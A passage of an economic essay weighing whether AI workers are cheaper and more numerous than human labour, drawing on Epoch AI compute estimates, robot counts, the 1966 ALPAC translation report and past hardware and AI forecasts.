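Catanzaro was talking about a team that develops AI, which needs computing to train models and run experiments. At $2.50 an hour, 1,000 H100 chips running day and night cost about $22 million a year, while ten researchers at $120 an hour cost about $2.4 million. The computing costs nine times as much as the people, but the team could not save money by hiring people to do the chips' arithmetic. His remark would be evidence about whether AI is cheaper than labour only if a large part of the computing bill were for agents doing work his staff would otherwise do,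 and the remark doesn't suggest that.

AI developers are the extreme case. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic needs that computing to train its models and run them for paying customers, so its spending reflects how much AI people are buying from it.

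Uber's case is more relevant because Uber is a customer. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in April 2026 that the AI budget he thought he would need was "blown away already". Uber spent the money on coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and Axios says he had used up the whole year's budget.

Uber spent more on the tools than it had planned, but this doesn't mean that they cost more than the engineers. Neither Axios nor Rogelberg gives the size of the budget or says that Uber replaced anyone. The tools seem to have supplemented the existing staff. Engineers may have used up the budget because the tools were useful, because they used them wastefully, or both.

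A firm that adds AI to its workforce should compare the fees with the value of the extra output. An engineer who earns $120 an hour costs about $240,000 a year. If that engineer uses $2,000 worth of tokens a month, the AI adds 10% to the cost and pays for itself if it raises the value of the engineer's work by more than 10%. Even a token bill as large as the salary would be worth paying if the AI more than doubled that value. Nobody outside Uber can tell whether its AI spending pays for itself, because the reports give the spending but not the output.

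The third example in Axios' article suggests the opposite. Amos Bar-Joseph, who runs Swan AI, boasted about his Anthropic bill and said that he was growing his business "with intelligence, not headcount". He seems to be buying AI instead of hiring people, so his large bill suggests that he considers AI better value. However, one founder's social media post is weak evidence that he is right.

Spending on AI can also lead to layoffs even if AI doesn't take over the work. Rogelberg reports that Meta planned to lay off about 8,000 employees, 10% of its staff, partly to offset its other investments. If those investments are mainly in AI, the layoffs would help pay for AI, but they would not show that it can do those employees' work or do it more cheaply.

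### The 23% study

Rogelberg also cites a 2024 MIT study to support Catanzaro. According to the article, automation made economic sense in only 23% of roles where vision is a main part of the work, and people were cheaper in the other 77%. Other articles repeat these figures as if they applied to AI in general.

*Beyond AI Exposure*, by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, examines computer vision, meaning systems that interpret images. For each task, the researchers estimated how accurate a system would have to be, what it would cost to build and run, and how much a firm would save in wages. They found that firms would save money by automating tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for visual work. Most jobs combine visual tasks with many others, so automating the visual part would usually leave the rest of the job to a person.

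Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye, so a machine that did this perfectly would save around $14,000 a year. That is too little for one small bakery to pay for developing, installing and maintaining a vision system, but a company that sold the same system to thousands of bakeries could spread the cost. The researchers made this point too, and expected both falling costs and shared services to speed up automation.

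The study therefore doesn't support Catanzaro's remark about a large computing bill, because the obstacle in the bakery was the fixed cost of building a custom system for a small amount of work. The result also describes the technology of its time. Firms can now send a photograph to a general model and pay a small fee for each answer, so for many tasks they no longer have to train their own system. Applying the 23% figure to current AI assumes that this change made no difference.

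Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, later worked with Gundlach on *The Price of Progress*. That paper is more up to date, but it measures only the price of AI and doesn't compare it with wages, so it doesn't update the 23% figure.

General models have not removed all the fixed costs. Someone still has to connect the model to a firm's records, write instructions and find out how often it fails. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A firm in the same position would still need a person to check and finish the work.

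## How many AI workers and robots there can be

If computers can run only a few million AI workers, people will go on doing most of the world's work however cheap AI becomes. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates how many digital workers a single company could run. A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much in a day as one person, on tasks the AI can do.

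Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The subtitle refers to "tens of millions", which is above the median but well within the interval.

### From chips to digital workers

The estimate starts with the number of chips. Since chips differ in speed, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. In its *AI Chip Sales*, for example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Denain and colleagues estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2025 and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. They assumed that chips doing inference reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which gives about 10^25 FLOP a day.

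OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, so Epoch AI guesses that the model uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token. At two FLOP per parameter, each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and OpenAI's chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Usage figures give a similar result. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for companies that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. The combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were processing 35 trillion tokens a day, which Denain and colleagues took as some support for their estimate. It is weaker support than it appears, because Google's totals very likely include the text that users send in, as Epoch AI noted in a later analysis.

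The last step is to divide by the number of tokens that equal one person's workday, but possible values for that number differ by a factor of more than 30.

| How a workday converts into tokens | Tokens per workday | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| A person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 needs 100,000 tokens for an hour of human work | 800,000 | 24 million |
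| GPT-5 needs 1 million tokens for an hour of human work | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The lower two rows use METR's software tasks. They are the better guide for this kind of work because they are based on the number of tokens an AI uses for a job, instead of an assumption that an AI token is equivalent to a human one. Denain and colleagues kept the first row in the mixture because how AI tokens compare with human ones depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need, if the person's tokens are estimated from the speed of thought.

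Some of the assumptions favour the AI. If half the AI's attempts fail, each finished task takes twice as many tokens and the number of digital workers halves. The estimate also leaves out the people who check the work. And OpenAI was already using most of those 19 trillion tokens to answer its customers, so it could have run 7 million digital workers only by turning many of those customers away.

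### Ability limits how many are useful

Seven million digital workers could not have taken over 7 million jobs, because there are many tasks that GPT-5 cannot do however much computing power it uses. Suppose AI can do half the work of the world's 30 million or so software engineers. Their employers could then use about 15 million digital workers but no more, because people would still have to do the other half of the work.

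The scale claim can therefore fail in one occupation and hold in another. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI companies employ about 10,000 people in total, so even the low end of its range for digital workers would give them 40 per employee. If AI could do all of their research, they would have enough digital workers for it, but the research might not go much faster, because a month-long experiment takes a month however many researchers there are. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, limits on parallel work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

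AI already replaces some human help without replacing whole jobs. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed American adults by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they used to give to a coworker or contractor.

### The world's stock of chips

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.2 million). About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference. Half of the end-2025 fleet could run about 13 million digital workers, at the same rate as before of roughly 15 per H100-equivalent.

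Five leading AI labs use only a minority of the world's AI chips. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100 chips, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 600,000. With OpenAI's, the total was about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at about 20 million. Installing chips takes a few months, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running by then. Many of the chips outside these labs run smaller companies' models or the systems that select what people see on Instagram and YouTube.

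If all 20 million chips ran inference as productively as OpenAI's, they could support about 290 million digital workers. This is far more than anyone could deploy in practice, since chips also have to train models and serve existing users, but it is a fair test of whether the hardware exists.

In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed reached a much lower number by starting from model fees. In METR's tests, AI did 13 hours of human work for about $80 in fees, or roughly $6 an hour. That was half Amazon's hourly price for renting an H100, so one chip would do the work of two people. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could then replace 8 million people, under 1% of the world's billion or so knowledge workers. The estimate depends heavily on the rental price. At the $2.50 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for a large buyer, $6 pays for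 2.4 hours of chip time, and the estimate falls to 1.7 million people.

Estimates based on the brain depend heavily on how much computation a brain is assumed to perform. An H100 does about 10^15 useful FLOP/s. Twenty million H100s equal 20 million brains if a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, as Cotra estimated, but only 200 brains at 10^20, the lower estimate of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Epoch AI made the same comparison for OpenAI alone and got about 100,000 workers at 10^15 FLOP/s. It describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million, which suggests that both the ratio and the subtitle come from an earlier version of the calculation.

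Token counts are a better guide than comparisons with the brain, as they were for cost, because they measure what a model actually uses to finish a task.

### Long jobs need much more hardware

Before warning of a computing shortage in May 2026, Epoch AI calculated how much text the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. These chips, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, made up about 40% of global computing power for AI. The calculation assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model about as capable as GPT-5.

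For every token a model writes, the chip has to fetch a stored record of all the preceding text from memory, which takes longer as the text grows. Epoch AI checked its formulas against 111 real test runs and lowered its results to match. The last two columns of the table convert these results into numbers of digital workers, using the two rates from METR's tasks.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Workers at 8 million tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 a day |
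|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (ordinary questions) | 20 billion | 220 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 65 million | 650 million |
| 128,000 (long agent sessions) | 500 million | 5 million | 54 million |

The middle row is reasonably close to the 290 million for all the world's chips. The same chips support one-fortieth as many workers in the bottom row as in the top row. Agents that have to keep a whole company's records in context could be scarce for years after AI that answers short questions has become plentiful. Memory speed matters as much as FLOP/s for such work, and a count of H100-equivalents doesn't measure it.

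### How soon AI workers could outnumber people

About 3.6 billion people are in the world's labour force. Epoch AI reports that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at that rate too. The table shows how long it would take for AI workers to match the human labour force in number, starting from the 20 million H100-equivalents that should have been running by mid-2026. It holds the computing power per AI worker constant.

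| Basis of the count | Workers on 20 million H100-equivalents | Years to 1 billion knowledge workers | Years to 3.6 billion workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | 290 million | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| caseymilkweed | 40 million | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 20 million | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 17 million | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Brain at 10^20 FLOP/s | 200 | 17 | 18 |

At the high end of Epoch AI's range, the existing chips could run 12 billion digital workers. The column for knowledge workers is more meaningful, because chips alone cannot do physical work such as cooking or driving.

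These growth figures could be too low, because chips and software are getting better at inference in particular. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the cost of inference kept falling tenfold a year, as caseymilkweed assumed, there would be enough computing power for 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. But competition can also lower prices without any saving in computing.

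Demand could also rise faster than either. Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a given model grows 3.4-fold. People use AI for searches, films and games as well as for work, so some of the new capacity will not compete with human workers.

### Money, memory and power

Growth at 2.5-fold a year is very expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending would have to rise about 1.9-fold a year to sustain that growth. It would reach $3.7 trillion in 2028, over 3% of today's world output, and exceed all of today's world output within about seven years. Growth at this rate therefore could not last the 17 or 18 years shown in the last row of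 the table. Anyone who accepts that row's estimate of the brain, and thinks AI needs as much computing as a brain, has good reason to believe the scale claim.

For the other rows, slower growth only postpones the crossing. If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and spending then stops rising, the stock would still pass 247 million H100-equivalents in early 2030 because chips keep improving. That is enough for 3.6 billion digital workers on Epoch AI's median estimate. With one H100-equivalent per worker, as in the row for a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, reaching 3.6 billion workers would take until about 2039. Both dates ignore chips that wear out. A fall in spending would push them back further. That could happen if customers stop paying for more AI, since the big cloud companies already invest about as much as their operations bring in.

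Chip factories may not be able to expand as fast as AI budgets. The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes this memory as perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Nearly all advanced AI chips are also made by one manufacturer, TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A war over Taiwan could almost completely stop the stock of AI chips from growing.

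Dean (2025) estimated these limits in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. He expected memory and packaging (the step that joins memory to processor) to limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year until 2027. He expected no shortage of silicon wafers before then, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. Once their share approached 40%, he expected wafers to become the bottleneck and slow growth to about 1.25-fold a year. With chips getting 1.35 times more efficient each year, total additions of computing power would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. If the stock grew at only that rate from now on, the gap of 2.7 years in the table would become just under five years, and the gap for a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would become ten.

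Power looks like a smaller problem. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If each H100-equivalent runs 15 digital workers, each worker needs around 75 watts. Running 3.6 billion of them would take about 270 gigawatts, a fifth of the 1,350 gigawatts that Dean projected for all American power plants in 2027. The more efficient chips he expected by then would roughly halve the power needed. AI data centres had a few tens of gigawatts in late 2025, so supplying these workers would require a very large construction programme. Connecting new sites to the grid could delay it by years, but the world's power industry could manage it.

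For work done on a computer, people can therefore remain more numerous than AI workers for another decade or two only if investment collapses, if AI needs much more computing per task than the tests suggest, or if AI can do too few tasks. The last condition concerns AI's ability and has little to do with how many AI workers there can be.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

Agents may already outnumber people at OpenAI's research organisation. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reported that the organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Sarah Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer, and her article promotes its products. She counts eight hours as a workday but does not explain whether these are hours the agents ran or hours a person would have needed. The two can differ greatly because agents work fast but also waste effort. People still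 set the research priorities and judge the results.

The use of AI agents is growing quickly, and people are giving them larger tasks. According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the share of individual users who had given the company's coding agent, Codex, a task worth more than an hour of human time reached 70% in May 2026.

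Anthropic reportedly has roughly 30,000 agents running at once. If they run day and night, they work as many hours as 90,000 people on eight-hour days. The company's 1.2 million H100-equivalents could support many more agents, but Anthropic needs most of its computing for training and customers.

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts into about a million written tokens per employee per day. At the METR rates, that equals between 0.125 and 1.25 digital workers per employee. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for perhaps 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. These figures don't measure how much useful work the AI did, but they show that large employers can already get AI labour in quantities comparable to their own workforce.

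### Robots

The scale claim is strongest for physical work. If a billion people do knowledge work, about 2.6 billion do something else, and most of their jobs involve manual work. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. That is one robot for every 560 of those 2.6 billion workers. If the number of robots kept growing by 9% a year, it would take 73 years to reach one per worker. Most of these robots are also fixed arms that repeat a few movements, such as welding the same joint on every car, so they can't take over a cleaner's or a plumber's job.

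Robots wear out, so factories would have to keep replacing them. If those 2.6 billion people each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 5.2 trillion hours in total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a robot body lasts 20,000 hours. If robots worked as fast as people, doing all that work would wear out 260 million bodies a year, nearly three times the number of motor vehicles the world builds annually. Running robots around the clock reduces the number needed at any moment but not the number built each year, because each one wears out sooner.

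Price is less of an obstacle than it was. The Chinese company Unitree offered its small G1 humanoid from $16,000 in 2024, and the following year 1X took orders for a household robot, NEO, at $20,000. Over 20,000 hours, a $20,000 body costs $1 an hour. But what an employer pays for an hour's worth of human output is

price ÷ (working life in hours × speed relative to a person)

A robot that works at half human speed and lasts 2,000 hours costs $20 for each hour of human work it replaces, before repairs and supervision. That is less than many American hourly wages but about 20 times what the median worker in the world earns per hour. Supervision can cost more than the machine. 1X planned to have its staff remotely steer its NEO robot through chores it could not yet do, and a robot with a human operator saves no labour unless the operator can handle several at once.

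Factories are easier for robots than homes are, but Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, still installed far fewer than it planned. In 2011, when the company employed about a million people, its founder, Terry Gou, announced that it would go from 10,000 robots to a million within three years. The robots would take over simple jobs such as spraying, welding and assembly. By late 2016 Foxconn had installed about 40,000. Final assembly stayed largely manual because it involves tiny screws and flexible cables and the design changes every year.

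Foxconn had the money, the factories and a strong reason to replace workers whose wages were rising, but its stock of robots grew only about fourfold in five years. OpenAI's stock of computing power grew 17-fold in two. A new chip can run existing software once it is installed, but each of Foxconn's robots needed tools and programming for its particular job. General-purpose humanoids could avoid much of that work if one trained model could control them all. Even then, if the number of robots grew 40% a year from today's level, it would take about 19 years to match the number of people who do physical work.

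## How earlier forecasts about cost and computing power turned out

In 1966 a committee of American scientists concluded that human translators were better and cheaper than machine translation, and that there was a surplus of them. Government agencies had spent about $20 million in ten years on machine translation and related research, mainly in the hope of reading Soviet science, and they wanted advice on whether to continue. *Language and Machines* (Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, 1966), usually called the ALPAC report, concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

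There was in fact a surplus of translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Some translators would work for $6 per 1,000 words or less. The committee saw little reason to mechanise a small, poorly paid trade with fewer than 5,000 workers.

### The calculation for translation

The committee's cost appendix, *Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation*, gives a formula for what an agency would save by handing its staff raw machine output, meaning output that nobody has corrected:

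*S* = *C_H* − *C_M* − *W* × *N* × (*T_M* − *T_H*)

*S* is the saving per 1,000 Russian words. *C_H* and *C_M* are the costs of human and machine translation, *W* is the agency's cost per hour of a reader's time, and *N* is the number of readers. *T_H* and *T_M* are the hours a reader needs for the human and machine translations.

The Joint Publications Research Service charged $21.60 for 1,000 Russian words. The machine's version cost $7.63, of which only $3.21 was for computing. Typing the Russian text into the machine cost $4.09, and typing out the result cost the rest. A reader's time cost $10 an hour, and reading took 0.16 hours for raw output against 0.08 hours for a human translation. The formula then becomes

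*S* = $21.60 − $7.63 − $10 × *N* × 0.08 = $13.97 − $0.80 × *N*

| Readers | Saving per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| 1 | $13.17 |
| 10 | $5.97 |
| 17 | $0.37 |
| 18 | −$0.43 |
| 175 | −$126.03 |

Raw output saves money only when a document has 17 or fewer readers. One agency routinely printed 175 copies of about 90% of the documents it had translated, so the committee expected raw output to lose money in most cases.

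The readers' extra time corresponds to the checking cost in the first section's formula. Free machine translation would have raised the break-even point only to 27 readers, while making the output as easy to read as a human translation would have removed the break-even point.

Machine translation with human correction cost $36.18 per 1,000 words. This was less than the Air Force's own translators, at about $40, but more than outside contractors, at $33, or the Joint Publications Research Service, at $21.60. An agency that needed 50,000 words a day would have had to employ 22 people to run the machine and correct its work, 14 of them proficient in Russian, while 25 translators could have produced the same amount without the machine.

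### Whether the committee was right in 1966

The weakest number in the formula is the reading time. The appendix assumes that raw output takes twice as long to read, based on the committee's own experiment. The main report also describes an American Institutes for Research study in which readers of raw output were only 21% slower. If that means 21% more time, the break-even point rises from 17 readers to 83. But those readers also understood 25% to 29% less than readers of human translations, and the formula has no term for misunderstanding. The formula also assumes that somebody reads every copy in full, which makes machine translation look worse than it was.

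Neither problem means the machines of 1966 were worth using. Even with the shorter reading time, using them for a document with 175 readers would have lost about $15 per 1,000 words. The samples in the report are also very hard to follow. One system translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another gave up to five English alternatives for a single Russian word.

In *ALPAC*, a retrospective, the machine translation historian Hutchins (1996) agrees that the committee was right to be sceptical about quality and value for money. He mainly criticises it for considering only the American government's need to read Russian and ignoring businesses and other languages. He also thinks the report ended most American funding for some twenty years. If so, the forecast helped cause the outcome it predicted, which makes its accuracy harder to judge.

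Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, told the committee that if machine translation was possible at all, it would become economical because computers were improving so fast. He would not guess when, since researchers still lacked basic knowledge. He treated ability and cost as separate questions, and his forecast has held up much better than the committee's. The committee gave no date, but many readers took its verdict to mean that machine translation had failed for good.

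### Translation since then

Two terms in the formula have fallen to almost zero. Most text is now digital, so nobody has to type it in, and at $10 per million tokens, a language model writes 1,000 words for a little over a cent. Modern output also reads smoothly, so *T_M* is close to *T_H* for ordinary documents.

The price of human translation has changed much less. American consumer prices have risen about tenfold since 1966, so the old rate of $16 per 1,000 English words equals about 16 cents a word today. A January 2026 item that Hult (2026) forwarded to a linguistics mailing list gives 15 to 30 cents a word for human work, and 5 to 15 cents for correcting machine output. The source is weak, but the figures suggest that human translators, unlike machines, never became much cheaper.

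Suppose a human translation now costs $150 per 1,000 words, a reader's time is worth $60 an hour, and an unedited machine translation takes 5% longer to read. The extra time costs 24 cents per reader for every 1,000 words, so the machine translation saves money for up to about 625 readers. If it takes no longer to read, it saves money for any number of readers.

The formula still leaves out the cost of mistakes, and people have kept their advantage where mistakes are expensive. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* explains that clients in law and medicine pay extra for human work for this reason. For other documents, many customers buy a machine draft checked by a person, for about 40% less than a conventional translation. One effect has been that customers translate more.

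Employment fell later than prices would suggest. Michigan Public reported in June 2024 that the expected mass loss of translators' jobs had not arrived. But economists had already found signs of weaker demand. *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares American local labour markets after Google Translate launched as an app in 2010, and finds that translator employment did worse where people used it more. The underlying paper, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, covers 695 such markets and confirms the result with a second statistical method meant to isolate the app's effect. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wage is below the economy-wide average.

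Surveys of translators point the same way, though translators who have lost work may be more likely to answer. CNN's *Like digging 'your own professional grave'* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors in which more than a third of translators had lost work to generative AI and 43% had lost income. *Face à l'IA, 37 % des traducteurs littéraires interrogés envisageraient de changer* (Solym, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 1,785 European literary translators, 37% of whom had thought about changing profession. About a third had been offered work correcting machine translations, and two-thirds of those had refused.

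Translation in China shows that an occupation can keep its workers even as the price of their work falls. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) reports that the country has about 6.87 million translation workers and that their number is still growing by 0.9% a year, although the industry's measured output shrank in 2025. Machines complete nearly 30% of translation jobs without human help and produce the first draft of another 40%. The output figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, so some of the decline is work that has moved to them.

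In an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), four translators described how prices had changed. Good written translation cost 350 to 500 yuan per 1,000 characters in 2017, and 150 to 200 yuan or less is now common. This overstates the fall a little, because the 2017 range is for high-end work. One of the four, who owns a translation company, can charge up to 8,000 yuan a day for specialised medical interpreting, compared with 3,500 yuan a day for interpreting in 2017. Beginners suffer most, because machines now do the cheap jobs that used to give them experience.

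In 1966, the committee quoted a physicist who complained that correcting machine output had taken him at least as long as translating from scratch would have. A translator in Wales makes the same complaint about AI output in Cambrian News' *The human touch*, and adds that the work pays much less. The committee treated the time spent on corrections as a cost to the employer. When employers pay by the word and translators have few alternatives, the translators bear much of that cost.

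Human translators were therefore cheaper than machines in 1966, but for most ordinary documents they no longer are. The claim that human labour is more plentiful is weaker than the number of translators suggests, because machines can supply as many translated words as anyone wants.

### When machines overtook human computers

"Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, work that machines later did without needing a person at each step. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the economist William Nordhaus, measures the change. Its unit is roughly the output of someone who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The costs in the table are in 2006 dollars.

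| Method or period | Cost of a million standard calculations | Improvement over hand calculation |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | $458 | – |
| Late 19th century | $146 | 3 times |
| 1900–1939 | $92 | 5 times |
| 1940s | $26 | 18 times |
| 1960s | 3.4 cents | 14,000 times |
| 2000–2006 | $0.00000000014 | 3 trillion times |

For most of a century, machine calculation improved by around 3% a year, about as fast as the rest of the economy. A 1909 comparison by Burroughs, which made adding machines, helps explain why. A clerk on $8 a week took nine minutes to add up some columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Because the clerk still had to press the keys, the cost of the work could not fall below a sixth of what it had been, however cheap the machine became.

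In 1946, a person could still beat a calculating machine at arithmetic. In a contest in Tokyo that year, a Japanese postal official with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four out of five events. He averaged 75 seconds on the additions, compared with 120 for the American.

By then, electronic computers were removing the need for an operator at each step. Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to around 1944. The cost of a calculation fell by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980, and by about 47% a year after that (he gives these as logarithmic rates of 37% and 64%). Relative to wages, calculation became 73 trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006.

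A 1940 forecast of the cost of calculation, based on ninety years of good data, would have been badly wrong within a decade. This is a warning against assuming that a slow trend will continue, but it is only one case, and calculation was unusually easy to automate. Its rules are exact, and a working machine is almost always right, so there is little to check. By the 1960s computers had made arithmetic 14,000 times cheaper than it was by hand, but corrected machine translation still cost more than human translation by the Joint Publications Research Service, because nobody knew which operations would produce a good translation.

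### Forecasts based on the brain

Several forecasters tried to date the arrival of human-level AI by estimating when computers would match the brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec put the brain at 10^13 operations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. His article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, finished in 1997, raised the estimate to 10^14. He reasoned that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, and that the brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina.

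The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more ambitious forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2019.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Met in 2003 by Virginia Tech's System X, for about $5 million |
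| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 | 2030 | Met by about 2017, when a $699 graphics card did 1.1 × 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1997: 10^14 in cheap machines | 2020s | Met in 2025, if a $2,000 graphics card counts as cheap |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 10^12 for $1,000 | 2009 | Met in 2008 by a $299 graphics card |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | 2019 | Missed by a factor of about 1,500 |

These scores are generous, because a graphics card does many simple operations at once, can't run every program at full speed, and needs a computer around it. Even so, Moravec's hardware forecasts were very good. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an early version of Nordhaus's study, used an approach taken from Moravec's work, although Nordhaus found errors in some of Moravec's data and rechecked the data against original sources.

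Kurzweil's forecast was wrong because the trend changed. He expected the computing power that $1,000 buys to grow 20,000-fold between 2009 and 2019, doubling every eight or nine months. It grew about 13-fold, or 29% a year. Counting chips that do the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI reduces the shortfall in 2019 to a factor of around 200.

The forecasts of ability fared almost the opposite way from the hardware forecasts. Moravec's supercomputer arrived seven years early, but nobody could make it think like a person. Kurzweil's hardware was late, yet his prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 no longer looks extreme. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that judges in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil and others have proposed much longer tests, so this result doesn't establish that his prediction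 has come true. The $1,000 budget was still a poor guide to ability, because OpenAI could spend many thousands of times more on the machines that trained the model.

Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to produce one. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine that does 10^13 operations per second would need almost 1,000 years to train it, so System X could not have produced GPT-3 even if its owners had known how.

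### Cotra's forecast and its revisions

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, dealt with this problem by estimating the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI with an effect on the world as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates on several comparisons with biology. The lowest was all the computation in a human brain from birth to adulthood, about 10^24 FLOP, and the highest was all the computation in the brains of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which combine the size of the brain with the amount of training that artificial networks need.

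She then forecast when someone could afford that much computing, which gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. That date is still far off, but three of the inputs can already be compared with what happened.

- **Spending.** Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent roughly $500 million on training Grok 4, which came out that year. She was within a factor of about two.
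- **Hardware.** She expected computing per dollar to double about every two and a half years, or 32% a year. That is close to the rates of 26% to 49% that Epoch AI has measured for different periods and kinds of chip.
- **Efficiency.** She expected the computing needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range from five to 14 months.

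Cotra was nearly right about money and chips but expected software to improve much too slowly. Over five years, halving the computing needed every two and a half years cuts it to a quarter, while halving it every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. Her lowest comparison also failed, because GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in training, 20 times the figure for a human childhood, and did not transform the economy.

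Cotra moved her forecasts earlier as evidence came in. In August 2022 she gave a 50% chance by 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In a published discussion in November 2023, her median forecast was 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The questions differ, so the dates are not directly comparable.

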